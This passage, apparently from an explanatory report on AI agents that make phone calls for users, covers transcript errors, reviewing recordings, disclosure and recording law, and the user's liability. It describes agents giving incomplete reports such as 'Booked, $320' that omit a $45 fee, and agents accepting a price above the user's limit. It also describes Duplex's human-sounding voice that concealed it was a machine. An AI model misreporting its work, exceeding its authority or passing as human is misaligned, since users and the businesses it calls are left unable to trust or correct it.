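An agent may also have several questions for the user. Asking her separately about the fee, the worn hose and the pickup time would cost her $15 and keep the receptionist waiting three times. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a budget for interruptions and adds a surcharge of 1 − *v*/10 to each question, where *v* is the value a language model assigns to it. A question scored 9 therefore adds 0.1, and one scored 2 adds 0.8. On the garage call, the agent could ask the receptionist whether anything else needs settling, then send the user one message covering everything.

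*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on office work and computer use, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks and that recovering from a badly timed one takes effort. During a phone call, the agent can't wait for a convenient moment in the user's day, but it can wait until the garage has given the full price. If it asks about $320 before the fee comes up, the user will be deciding on an incomplete price. The latest sensible moment to ask is just before the agent has to say yes or no.

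The research does not cover phone calls, where a third person waits while the user thinks. The receptionist may hang up during the wait, which makes asking more likely to fail. If she does so on one call in ten, the average cost of asking rises from $14.60 to $16.84, still about half the cost of declining. Tom's Guide reports that many businesses hang up on Muse, though it attributes this to spam and frustration with bots, not to waits.

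### Errors that never trigger a question

The calculation assumes the agent knows it has a decision to make. If it mishears the $45 fee as $25, as in the earlier example, the total seems to be within the limit and the agent doesn't ask the user. Duplex's self-monitoring had the same limitation in principle, because a system can alert an operator only to problems it detects.

A live transcript doesn't fully solve this, because the user sees the speech recognizer's text. If the recognizer wrongly wrote "$25", she reads "$25" too. Asking her about every price would not help either, because the question would contain the wrong figure. She could catch the error by listening to the audio, and the garage could catch it if the agent reads the total back.

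Some errors leave signs that software can detect without understanding the mistake. The other person may repeat a question, say "no" several times or ask for a human. In the test booking where the manager asked about children, he also seemed confused at several points and asked again for the party size and date. Duplex repeated its answers, and the booking succeeded. A service could still alert the user when the other person asks the same question a third time. This would cause some needless interruptions, but it wouldn't rely on the agent to judge whether the call is going well.

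### Ending the call and phoning back

The agent can also end the call without a decision. It tells the garage it has to check the price, asks how long the offer stands and says when it will ring back. The user can then read the message carefully, look at another garage's prices and reply when it suits her, and the receptionist can serve other customers.

Suppose 95 percent of users reply before noon, and the agent still gets the slot on 85 percent of second calls. About 19 percent of attempts then fail because the user doesn't reply in time or the slot has gone. With the same $5 interruption and $32 loss as before, phoning back costs $11.16 on average.

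The agent can also combine the two methods. It asks the user while the garage waits and, if the user doesn't answer within 30 seconds, promises the garage it will call back. Out of 100 users, 70 answer during the call, another 25 reply by noon, and five never reply.

| What the agent does about the $365 price | Average cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Declines immediately | $32.00 |
| Asks while the garage waits, declines if there is no answer | $14.60 |
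| Ends the call, asks, and phones back | $11.16 |
| Asks while the garage waits, phones back if there is no answer | $7.80 |

These numbers depend on the assumptions, but the middle two rows are easy to compare. If both methods interrupt the user equally, phoning back is better whenever it fails less often than she misses a live question, which here is 30 percent of the time. A message she can answer at leisure probably bothers her less than an urgent one, which favors phoning back a little more.

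The agent's choice should depend on how easily it can reach the business again. A small garage that answers on the second ring is easy to phone back, but calling a dealership with a 15-minute queue means waiting again, possibly for someone who knows nothing about the quote. With the dealership, the agent should try hard to reach the user while it has someone on the line. If it has to hang up anyway, it should first ask for the receptionist's name, a reference number for the quote and, if possible, a direct line.

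The user can also make the second call herself. She needs only the price, the time offered and the name of the person to ask for, and the garage gets its answer from the person who will pay.

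## What can checking the recording afterwards catch and repair?

Suppose that after the garage call the user gets a message saying "Booked for Tuesday at nine, $320," which is under her $350 limit. But on the recording, the receptionist adds $45 for disposing of the old parts, and the agent answers "no problem." The user doesn't find out about the fee until she collects the car.

A call record can include the audio, a transcript that a speech recognizer makes from the audio, and a summary that a language model writes from the transcript. Each step can add new errors and usually keeps the earlier ones.

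| Layer | What it contains about the fee | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | "Plus $45 for disposal," then "no problem" | Nothing |
| Transcript | "Plus $25 for disposal," then "no problem" | The recognizer misheard the amount |
| Summary | Nothing | The language model left the fee out |

A user who distrusts the summary and reads the transcript finds a total of $345, still within her limit. Only the audio reveals the problem, and the audio is usually the hardest record to reach. Google Voice, an internet phone service, sends the notes from a recorded call in the body of an email, while the transcript and audio are in the app, according to Google (2026).

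### Errors in the audio and the transcript

The audio is the most reliable layer of the record, but it can be incomplete. Google's Hold for Me stops recording when the user comes back to the line, so it doesn't capture anything she agrees to after that. A recording also doesn't show what the receptionist wrote in the appointment book.

The transcript can also be wrong about what the agent said, because a service may copy the language model's text into it without checking the synthesized audio. The checklist Bogavelli and colleagues used for speech errors includes an agent saying "$115" instead of "$150". The user would then read $150 in the transcript, although the garage heard $115.

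Developers usually measure transcription by the word error rate, roughly the share of words the recognizer gets wrong. A low rate can hide errors in the few words that matter most. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that negotiate freight rates. Each agent had 77 calls with a program that played the trucking company, using 47 recorded lines at telephone sound quality. Two of the agents were chains of separate programs, and both used the same recognizer. They had word error rates of 6.0 and 4.9 percent, but got 13.0 and 12.6 percent of spoken amounts wrong. The third, built on OpenAI's GPT-Live, had error rates of 1.5 percent for words and 2.9 percent for amounts.

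One man recorded all the lines with a headset, and the calls did not go through a real phone network, so the error rates could be quite different for a receptionist in a noisy garage. But all three agents made errors on amounts at least about twice as often as on words in general. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcripts, also found that names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the errors it analyzed. Giving the system a list of workplace jargon helped more with names and terms than with numbers. A calling service could give its recognizer the names of the user and the garage, but it can't know the disposal fee in advance.

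A recognizer can also write down words that nobody said. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. In the spring of 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through it for *Careless Whisper* (2024). Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often makes speech slow and halting. About 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained invented text, and the rate was higher for clips with long pauses. In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter," and Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful, for example because they contained violence or made-up names.

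By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips that had reliably produced invented text still did so. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran those clips through services from five other companies. But they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show that the other services never produce invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several newer recognizers on noise recordings whose correct transcript is empty, and three systems from other developers produced invented text for 25 to 29 percent of the files.

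This matters for phone calls because they can include long stretches of hold music and silence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on sounds without speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3 percent of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). On another set of recordings, large-v3 did so 86.9 percent of the time, which *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) cut to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal signals. The 40.3 and 86.9 percent rates are too far apart for either to predict the rate for a garage's hold music. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) comes closer to that case because 600 of its 1,810 recordings without speech are music clips.

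The invented text often includes repeated acknowledgments, and an invented "okay" after the agent has named a price would look like consent. The 2025 study lists the most common inventions, and software can use the list to remove them. But on a phone call, a filter that deleted every "okay" would also delete the real ones. Marking the hold time and leaving it out of the transcript is safer.

### Errors in the summary

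A summary can omit details, as with the $45 fee, or add false ones. *FECT* (2025), which studies factual errors in AI-written claims about call-center conversations, gives the example of a call that contained only a voicemail. When a model was asked why the customer had called, its answer was that the call was about "the management system". An agent that reaches a garage's voicemail could produce a similarly confident report of a conversation that never took place.

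Some services also fill in fields such as the date and the name. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) measured how well voice agents capture such details from a simulated caller. In calls with three details, individual details were right 75 percent of the time, but all three were right in only 53 percent of calls. Dates were the easiest to capture and medication names the hardest, so someone who has an agent phone a pharmacy should check the drug's name first.

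A record is most misleading when it shows an agreement that nobody made. In the freight test, the simulated trucker sometimes said "ok" while the agent was still talking, to show that he was listening. This led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one chained agent, 2 of 15 with the other, and none with GPT-Live. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not test them statistically. The transcript of such a call would even include an "ok" that seems to support the false agreement, but the user could hear on the audio that it came in the middle of the agent's sentence.

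### What the services send back

Google's sample notification for the pizza errand, which Droid Life reproduced, confirms the extra pizza and the utensils but doesn't mention a price. Users can also review transcripts of calls the AI handles, according to a TechCrunch report that Gruber (2026) quotes.

Other services return more detail, by their own account. DialMCP separates the outcome, summary, commitments and any follow-up needed. Dialfetch pairs each answer with the words it came from, so a closing time of 9:00 PM comes with the quotation "We close at nine tonight." CALL-E lists the agreed terms, gives a confidence rating for whether the call succeeded, and quotes the conversation in support. AI Rudder, which makes CALL-E, acknowledges that an agent can report "Booked for 7pm" after mishearing the time.

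Quotations make a report much easier to check, but they can't show that the report is complete. "That's $320" is an accurate quotation from the garage call, but it omits the fee mentioned a few seconds later. A quotation from a faulty transcript also repeats the transcript's errors. A confidence score might not help either, because the agent did book the repair and could be rightly confident about that. A better report would list every amount and condition mentioned on the call, including those the agent treats as settled, and link each one to its place in the audio.

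### A review that takes a minute

With such a report, the user could check a typical call in about a minute. The times below are estimates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Compare the agreed terms with the call scope | 15 s |
| Play the audio wherever a price, date, condition or consent came up | 25 s |
| Play the last few seconds of the call | 10 s |
| Keep, correct or cancel the booking | 10 s |

The comparison catches clear departures from the scope, such as a booking for Friday when the user allowed only Tuesday to Thursday. It doesn't catch the fee, because $320 is an acceptable price.

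For the second step, the transcript is an index to the audio. The recognizer wrote $25 when the receptionist said $45, but software searching for amounts would still find the line, and the user would hear the right figure when she played it. Each clip should begin a few seconds before the commitment and run until the subject changes. Otherwise the user may hear the agent accept $320 and miss the fee. The end of the call should be checked separately, in case something said during the goodbyes undid a condition.

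If the recognizer missed the line about the fee altogether, the index won't contain it. For a short call, the user may as well play the whole recording. The Cafe Prague booking lasted about 37 seconds, which is less time than the review takes.

Some users can't listen to the audio, including deaf users and those who don't speak the language of the call. For them, the service can run a second recognizer over the recording and highlight the words where the two transcripts differ. Nobody is waiting on the line by then, so the second recognizer can be slower and more accurate. Koenecke and colleagues used a similar method to look for sentences that Whisper had invented. They ran each clip through Whisper twice, because the invented sentences usually changed from one run to the next.

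If one recognizer gets 13 percent of amounts wrong and the other 3 percent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 percent of amounts. The errors won't be fully independent, since a mumbled number is hard for any recognizer.

### What can still be undone

A mistake in a booking is usually the easiest to repair. If the user hears the $45 fee on Monday, she can ask the garage to drop it, accept the $365 or cancel, and the garage has probably lost only a little time.

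Reviewing the recording cannot undo a disclosure, although the user can still block a card if the agent read out its number. The user may be able to get a payment refunded, but this depends on the business cooperating. A review is also too late if the agent wrongly turned down the only free slot and another customer has taken it.

When a task has a deadline, the user can repair a mistake only if she checks the recording in time. Suppose she has to cancel a gym membership by five o'clock on Friday. The agent phones and reports "Cancelled," but on the recording the employee says that she must also confirm by email. If she listens at three on Friday, she can still send the email, but if she waits until Saturday, she has to pay for another month. The agent should therefore make such calls early enough to leave time for a review and a second call.

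The user also has to keep the record long enough. Google's Call Notes, which records and summarizes calls on Pixel phones, can delete notes automatically after a period the user chooses. Deleting a note removes the summary, transcript and recording together, according to Google's *Use Call Notes in Phone app*. If the note is deleted before the user collects her car, she has no record of the call to compare with the bill.

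### When a cancellation window works like approval

If the garage lets customers cancel for free until noon on Monday, the user can still approve or reject the agreement after the call. The agent should ask for this deadline before accepting and include it in the report. It should also ask when the garage will order the parts, because canceling after that may be expensive even if the deadline hasn't passed. If the garage is closed on Sunday, a user who checks the record that afternoon has only Monday morning to phone.

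A cancellation window resembles a provisional agreement, except that the booking stands if the user doesn't respond. A forgetful user may therefore keep a faulty booking, whereas with a provisional agreement she may lose a good one because the slot lapses.

Which is better depends on how often bookings are faulty and how much each mistake costs. Let *e* be the share of faulty bookings, *W* the cost of a faulty booking that stands, and *G* the cost of losing a good one. For a user who doesn't respond, the window costs *eW* on average and the provisional agreement costs *(1 − e)G*. The provisional agreement is better when

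*W / G > (1 − e) / e*

The share of users who respond does not affect the choice, as long as those who respond check equally well either way. In the earlier example with five details, 10 percent of bookings contained an error, or 2 percent if the agent read the details back. The provisional agreement is better only if a faulty booking is more than nine times as bad as a lost one at the 10 percent error rate, or more than 49 times as bad at the 2 percent rate.

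If losing the garage slot costs the user $40, as assumed before, the thresholds are $360 and $1,960. An overrun of $15 is far below both, so a cancellation window is enough for the brake repair. A $2,000 repair that the user never wanted is above both, so the agent should wait for her approval. The calculation leaves out the burden on the business, which has to find another customer whenever someone cancels late.

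### Who does the checking

Checking the record can catch or repair errors only if someone opens it, and users have little reason to do so when the agent reports success. Google's help page for Call Notes explains how to find a transcript but gives no figures on how often users do.

Suppose that 10 of 100 bookings are faulty, and that 30 of the 100 users carefully review their recordings. If a careful review catches 80% of faults, these users find 2.4 faulty bookings on average. A program that checks every call finds five, even if it misses half the faults. If it also wrongly flags one in ten good bookings, it sends 14 alerts in all, and each user who receives one has a specific reason to open the recording.

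A language model could do this first check, but the evidence on how well models review conversations is mixed. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model with human reviewers on 522 customer-support summaries. Both answered yes or no on whether each summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. The model did better than the human reviewers on almost every measure when compared with an expert's verdicts, and it worked about 15 times faster.

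*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found larger disagreements when people and two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. People and models largely agreed on how efficient the conversations were. But on whether the agent had reached the goal despite recognition errors, the models' scores for telecom calls were roughly four to nine times the human baseline. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another most on this measure, so it may be hard to judge. People and models also diverged widely on the safety of irreversible actions, which a user would most want the reviewer to get right.

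In a different field, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that GPT models missed 90.7 percent of the invented content in mental-health chatbots' replies. The researchers attributed this more to a lack of field-specific guidance than to the size of the models.

The studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest giving the reviewing model narrow questions. A model asked "Did this call go well?" tends to answer generously, while its answer to "What is the total, including every fee mentioned after the first price?" is easier to check against the $350 limit. The model also needs the audio or a second transcript, or it will miss the speech recognizer's mistakes.

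Gamut already has every DialMCP transcript checked after the call to verify that the agent introduced itself as an AI. A similar check could compare the listed commitments with the user's scope.

Review by people at the company is slower. Singh and colleagues' reviewers needed about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations a day. At that pace, 1,000 calls would take 67 to 100 working days. They scored the conversations in far more detail than checking a call for an extra fee would require, but even a five-minute review would be expensive for a haircut appointment.

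When a provider's staff do listen to a call, they often do so to improve the service, and they may hear it long after the user could have canceled anything. Google's Take a Message, which answers calls that the user misses or declines, lets her share the audio and transcript with the company. According to Google's *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private*, she can listen to the message before sharing it, and Google's support team reviews what she shares. The user decides whether to share the recording, even though the voice on it is the caller's.

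## What must the person who answers be told, and can they refuse?

The receptionist in the garage call has not agreed to anything so far. The user chose the errand, approved the call scope and accepted the service's terms, but that permission covers only the user's side of the conversation. The receptionist spends time on the call, and a company she has no dealings with may keep a recording of her voice. If she thinks the agent is a person, she also has no reason to speak in the way machines handle best, such as by giving the full price at once.

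Disclosure means telling the person who answers that the caller is an AI, who it is calling for, and whether it is recording the call. "Hi, I'm an AI assistant calling for Anna Weber, and I'm recording this call" takes about five seconds at the conversational speed given earlier. Few laws require all three disclosures. In the United States, the rules depend partly on what kind of phone the garage answers.

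### The dispute over Duplex's voice

In the recordings that Pichai played in May 2018, Duplex hesitated like a person and never said it was a machine. Many people objected, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration horrifying because Google had added "um" and "ah" to a voice that already passed for human. Within days Google promised that the finished product would identify itself.

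The hesitation sounds covered processing time. They also made the conversation more natural and so more likely to succeed, Google vice-president Scott Huffman said, according to Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*. "We're not trying to impersonate people with this," he said. But a sound that hides a delay also makes the voice seem human to the hostess, whatever its designers intended.

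A few weeks after the launch, Google let reporters answer Duplex's calls at a Thai restaurant in Manhattan. The agent asked Popular Science's reporter for a table and said that it was an automated service from Google and would record the call. When he asked whether it was a human or a computer, it answered that it was an automated Google service calling for a client, and the booking went ahead. The reporter knew what was calling and had no other customers to serve, so the test shows only that a booking can go through after the agent discloses that it is automated.

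When Google's search feature phones a business about prices, the call still opens with a statement that an automated system from Google is speaking for a user (Thubron, *Hate calling businesses?*).

### When a machine voice needs consent in the United States

The main federal rule on consent is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone services, confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), explains that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking. The ruling makes no exception for technology said to be equivalent to a live agent, so the restrictions apply however well an AI agent converses.

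Under the FCC's definition, even a single call made for one user is a robocall if it uses an artificial voice and reaches a line that the law protects. The call doesn't have to involve automatic dialing equipment, which is how the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) defines the word. The definition covers such ordinary calls even though the ruling's examples are mostly frauds, such as a cloned voice of President Biden telling New Hampshire voters to stay home.

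| Line the agent calls | Does an AI voice need prior express consent? |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone, including a business's | Yes |
| Home landline | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Emergency line or hospital room | Yes |
| Business landline | Generally no |

If the garage answers on an ordinary landline, the agent doesn't need its consent. A mechanic who works alone and gives customers his mobile number has the same protection as any other mobile user. The statute also covers services for which the called party pays, which might include some toll-free numbers. Since the user can't tell by sight whether a number is a mobile or a landline, the service should check the type of line before dialing.

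Consent has to be in writing only if the call advertises or sells something, which a call to book a repair doesn't do. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly release a phone number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. A mechanic who paints his mobile number on his van has arguably invited customers to ring it. But he may have had human callers in mind, and the 2024 ruling stresses that people can choose whether to receive AI calls. The argument is reasonable, but no court seems to have ruled on an AI that calls a business for a customer.

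It is also unclear who would have to pay. The statute allows $500 for each unlawful call and up to $1,500 for a willful one. In a 2015 order on messaging apps, the FCC concluded that with some apps the user, not the company, had sent the message, because the user chose who received it. A user who tells an agent to phone a particular mechanic seems to be in a similar position, but one who asks Muse to find a mechanic leaves more of the choice to Meta.

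Courts might not follow the FCC on any of this, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* in 2025 that federal trial courts need not accept the agency's reading of the statute. They would probably agree with the FCC on the central point, since, as the FCC notes, a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023.

The FCC's existing rules require a message in an artificial voice to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call. They don't require the caller to mention AI. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024), the agency proposed adding that requirement and asked whether a special tone should mark AI calls. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they use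 technology to speak for them, provided the call contains no advertising.

Two years later the agency had adopted none of this. The FCC's August *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) lists the proceeding under "Long-Term Actions", the category for matters on which US agencies expect to take no action within a year. A bill before Congress, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, according to the Congressional Research Service. The consent rule also remains in force. A conservative group asked for permission to place AI political calls to mobiles without consent, but *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules* (Cole, 2026) reports that the FCC said in October it did not intend to propose such a change before the midterm elections.

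### Laws that require the caller to mention AI

A US garage with a landline may therefore have no federal right to be told that the caller is a machine, though a garage in the European Union does. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The only exception relevant to ordinary calls is for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and a provider can hardly rely on it if its agent imitates human speech by saying "um".

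The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay parts of the Act, but under Article 50 it sought extra time only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content. The duty to inform falls on the company that provides the agent, so a private user does not have to work out the wording. A provider that breaks the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not give the person called a right to refuse, though someone who knows the caller is an AI can hang up.

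The best-known US state laws on bots are written for cases where a company uses a bot on a consumer, but in the garage call the consumer is the one using the bot.

- California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers bots on websites and apps. It forbids misleading people about a bot's identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. A phone call to a garage is outside it.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to admit it when a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations have to volunteer it in some high-risk conversations.
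- Maine has since 2025 forbidden businesses to let a chatbot pass as human with consumers unless they give clear notice.

California has a separate law on automatic dialing devices that play prerecorded messages. It has long required a live person to introduce the message, and since 2025 that person must also say if the voice is artificial. An agent that composes its replies during a single call probably doesn't meet the law's definition of such a device, because it has no prerecorded message.

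The duty to disclose that a caller is an AI is general in Europe but patchy in the United States, where Google's and Meta's agents place their calls. Whether most American businesses are told depends on the policy of the company that runs the agent.

### Consent to the recording

The rules on recording are older and stricter. US federal law and most states allow a recording if one party to the call consents, so the user's side can record without telling the garage. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone on the line to consent. A clear notice at the start of the call is usually enough, because a person who hears it and keeps talking has in effect agreed.

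When a call crosses state lines, the stricter rule may apply. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's law to calls a brokerage recorded in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. An agent that phones a Los Angeles garage for a user in Texas should therefore give notice. Google told Popular Science in 2018 that it would follow each state's law, so Duplex could record without notice in some states. Announcing the recording in every state is simpler and adds about two seconds to each call.

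California's general recording law protects only confidential conversations, which may not include a call about brake prices. But another section covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, whether or not they are confidential. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the state's supreme court held that this section applies to the parties to the call as well as to outsiders. A successful claim is worth $5,000 per violation.

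The company behind the agent also hears the call, and it is harder to say whether that requires consent. California forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without everyone's consent, and courts have disagreed about when a technology company counts as an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court treated a company that recorded visits to a client's website as an extension of the client, much like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court treated such a company as an outsider if it was capable of using the data for itself, even if it had never done so.

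*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to phone calls. Callers to customer service lines at companies such as Verizon sued Google because its software had listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human staff. They alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. In February 2025 the court ruled that this allegation was enough for the case to continue, without deciding whether it was true.

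The AI in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* was closer to a calling agent, because it held the conversation itself. A customer phoned a Domino's restaurant, and ConverseNow's AI took her order. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss her claim, again because she had plausibly alleged that ConverseNow could use the calls for its own purposes.

In the garage call the positions are reversed, but a receptionist in California could make the same argument against the service that phoned her. The service might answer that it is the user's tool, or that it is itself a party to the call because its program was speaking. These early rulings don't settle whether either answer would succeed. A provider that cannot use the calls for itself is in a stronger position than one that can but promises not to. If the provider wants to train on the calls, "I'm recording this call" may not be enough notice, because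 the receptionist could reasonably assume the recording is for the customer.

### How businesses refuse

The simplest way to refuse is to hang up, and a US business is generally free to do so. Tom's Guide says many businesses hang up on Muse but gives no figures, so the clearest case is still the insurance company that kept hanging up on a Meta employee's agent.

Muse does not seem to disclose on every call that it is an AI. In the Volvo call that a Meta employee published, the agent says whom it is calling for and that it is transcribing, but Engadget points out that it never explicitly says it is an AI. The published audio is a recreation, so the original wording may have differed. Someone who hears that the caller is transcribing might guess that it is a machine, or might picture a person taking notes.

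A business can also ask not to receive further calls. According to Google's help page for businesses, whoever answers can tell the agent "Please stop calling my business," or the owner can switch the calls off in the company's Google profile. The profile has separate switches for customers' bookings and for Google's own questions about opening hours, so a salon can refuse one and accept the other. A salon that refuses booking calls will lose customers who ask Google to book. A busy employee who says "stop calling" may also be making a decision that belongs to the owner.

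DialMCP's maker has the strictest published rules. Its agent must say at the start of the call that it is an AI, who it is calling for, and that it is recording. According to Gamut, the agent apologizes and ends the call if the other person objects to the AI or the recording. If someone asks for no more calls, their number goes on a permanent list that the service checks before every call by any user. Anyone can add a number to the list without an account. Because the calls come from the user's own number, the person who answered can also call back and reach a human.

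Each of these lists covers only one service, so a restaurant that wants no AI callers has to tell Google, Meta, Gamut and every new service separately. The national Do Not Call Registry doesn't help because it protects consumers, not businesses. A list shared by all the services would be an improvement.

The legal right to withdraw consent has also narrowed. Until November 2026, a person who had agreed to automated calls could revoke that consent by any reasonable method. Since 25 November, a caller may require a specific method, such as a keypress or a website, if it clearly announces the method on each call, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). This makes some sense for recorded messages, which cannot understand an objection. But an agent that can negotiate a repair can understand "don't call here again", so its maker has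 no good reason to send the mechanic to a website.

Capping each user's calls gives businesses only limited protection. DialMCP allows each user two calls a day to the same number, so a restaurant could still receive 80 calls in a day if 40 users want a table there. A limit on the total number of calls a business receives would protect it better. Google says it limits the number of calls for the same information, which should help most with questions such as opening hours, where one answer serves every customer.

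Google also does not offer these calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google gives no reason, but state laws on automatic dialing may be the reason. Minnesota's law, for example, covers devices that dial a number and deliver a "synthesized voice message". It requires the called party's prior consent or a live operator who obtains it before the message starts, and it has no general exemption for calls to businesses. Indiana has a similar law. However, these laws don't explain why smaller services call these states anyway. Recording laws are an unlikely explanation, because four of the five states require only one party's consent to record, while Google does call businesses in California, which requires everyone's.

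### What disclosure costs the user

Disclosure is controversial because it can change how people respond. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best experiment on phone calls, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a person or an AI. The AI sold as much as the company's proficient staff when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80 percent when it identified itself as an AI before the conversation began. Customers who knew were curter and thought the AI less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same. The effect was smaller if the AI identified itself late in the call, or if the customer had used AI before.

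A garage has more reason to stay on the line than those customers had, because it is gaining a customer, while they were hearing an unrequested sales pitch. Attitudes may also have changed in either direction over the past seven years. The 80 percent drop is therefore a poor forecast for bookings, but it makes it hard to argue that a five-second disclosure has no downside. The same experiment would be easy to run with restaurant reservations, but nobody seems to have published one.

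Refusing AI calls does the most harm to people who can't easily make the call themselves. If a clinic hangs up on an AI, a deaf user or one who doesn't speak the receptionist's language may have no quick alternative. Deaf callers already face hang-ups when they use relay services, in which a human operator reads aloud what they type. The FCC asks people not to hang up on relay calls, because some mistake the operator for a telemarketer.

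US disability rules require businesses open to the public to treat relay calls like any other call. This protection covers official relay services and doesn't automatically extend to commercial AI agents. The exemption the FCC proposed in 2024 would have removed legal risks for disabled callers, but it would not have required the people they called to stay on the line. It also would not have covered people who delegate calls because of a language barrier or anxiety.

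Some consumer advocates have also opposed blanket disclosure. In comments on the FCC's proposal, EPIC, a US privacy organization, joined consumer and legal aid organizations in arguing that an extra notice during the call was unwarranted for many calls that use generative AI, though they strongly supported requiring consent for some of these calls.

The case for telling the receptionist is still stronger. She is the one person on the call who did not choose to involve an AI, and she can't decide whether to talk to a machine unless she knows she is talking to one. Knowing also helps her do her job, because she can speak in complete sentences, treat a strange answer as a possible mishearing and read the booking back. If an agent conceals what it is and she finds out halfway through, she has reason to doubt everything else it has said, including the user's name. Businesses that feel deceived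 may also start hanging up on any caller with an unusual voice, which would hurt people who use speech devices.

When an agent discloses that it is an AI, it doesn't have to say why the user delegated the call. It can say "I'm an AI assistant calling for Anna Weber" whether Anna is deaf or busy. If she is deaf and a clinic objects to the call, the agent can ask her whether it may explain that, since it is her health information to share.

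Wording can also reduce refusals. The agent should give the reason for the call along with the disclosure: "Hi, I'm an AI assistant calling for Anna Weber, who'd like to book a brake repair with you. I'm recording this call. Is that all right?" The receptionist then learns within a few seconds that the caller is a machine and that it has a customer for her. If she says no, the agent should offer to have Anna ring or write instead, and then hang up. A company that delayed the disclosure until the end because of Luo and colleagues' result would break the European rule and record the receptionist without her knowledge.

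## Is the user bound by what the agent said?

Suppose Anna Weber has set a limit of $350, which nobody mentions to the garage. Her agent tells the receptionist that it is an AI calling for her, hears about the $45 fee and agrees to $365. The garage orders the parts. When Anna finds out, she refuses to pay more than $350.

Under US and English law, an oral agreement is usually enough for a contract, and courts interpret the words as the listener would reasonably have understood them. A receptionist who hears "That's fine, please book it" can take it as a yes. The dispute is about whether the agent's yes counts as Anna's. Courts have well-established rules for this when the caller is a human assistant, but much less experience when the caller is a program.

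### When a human assistant makes the call

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement has no legal force of its own, but the basic rules described here are widely accepted in US states. The person who delegates is the principal, and the person who acts for her is the agent. If Anna asks a human assistant, Ben, to phone the garage, Anna is the principal and Ben is the agent.

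Ben has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what Anna has told him, that she wants him to do it. She told him to spend at most $350 in total, so he has no actual authority to accept $365.

Anna may still have to honor the deal if Ben has apparent authority, which means that the garage reasonably believes he may act for her because of something she has said or done. Ben's own assurance isn't enough, or any stranger could spend her money by claiming to work for her. But Anna can create apparent authority without speaking to the garage, for example by putting Ben in charge of the booking or by paying for earlier repairs he arranged. A limit she gave only to Ben doesn't protect her if the garage had no reason to suspect it.

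She can also approve the deal afterwards, either in words or by acting as though it stands. Lawyers call this ratification, and it binds her as if Ben had been authorized from the start. But she has to know the important facts. If Ben reports "Booked, $320" and leaves out the fee, she doesn't ratify the $365 by dropping off the car. She probably does if he reported the full price and she didn't object. She also has to accept or reject the whole deal, so she can't keep the Tuesday appointment at $320 and refuse the fee.

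If Ben had no authority of either kind and Anna rejects the deal, the garage can usually claim its loss from Ben, because someone who acts for another person implicitly promises that he is allowed to. An AI calling agent, however, has no money to pay such a claim.

### Is a calling agent an agent in law?

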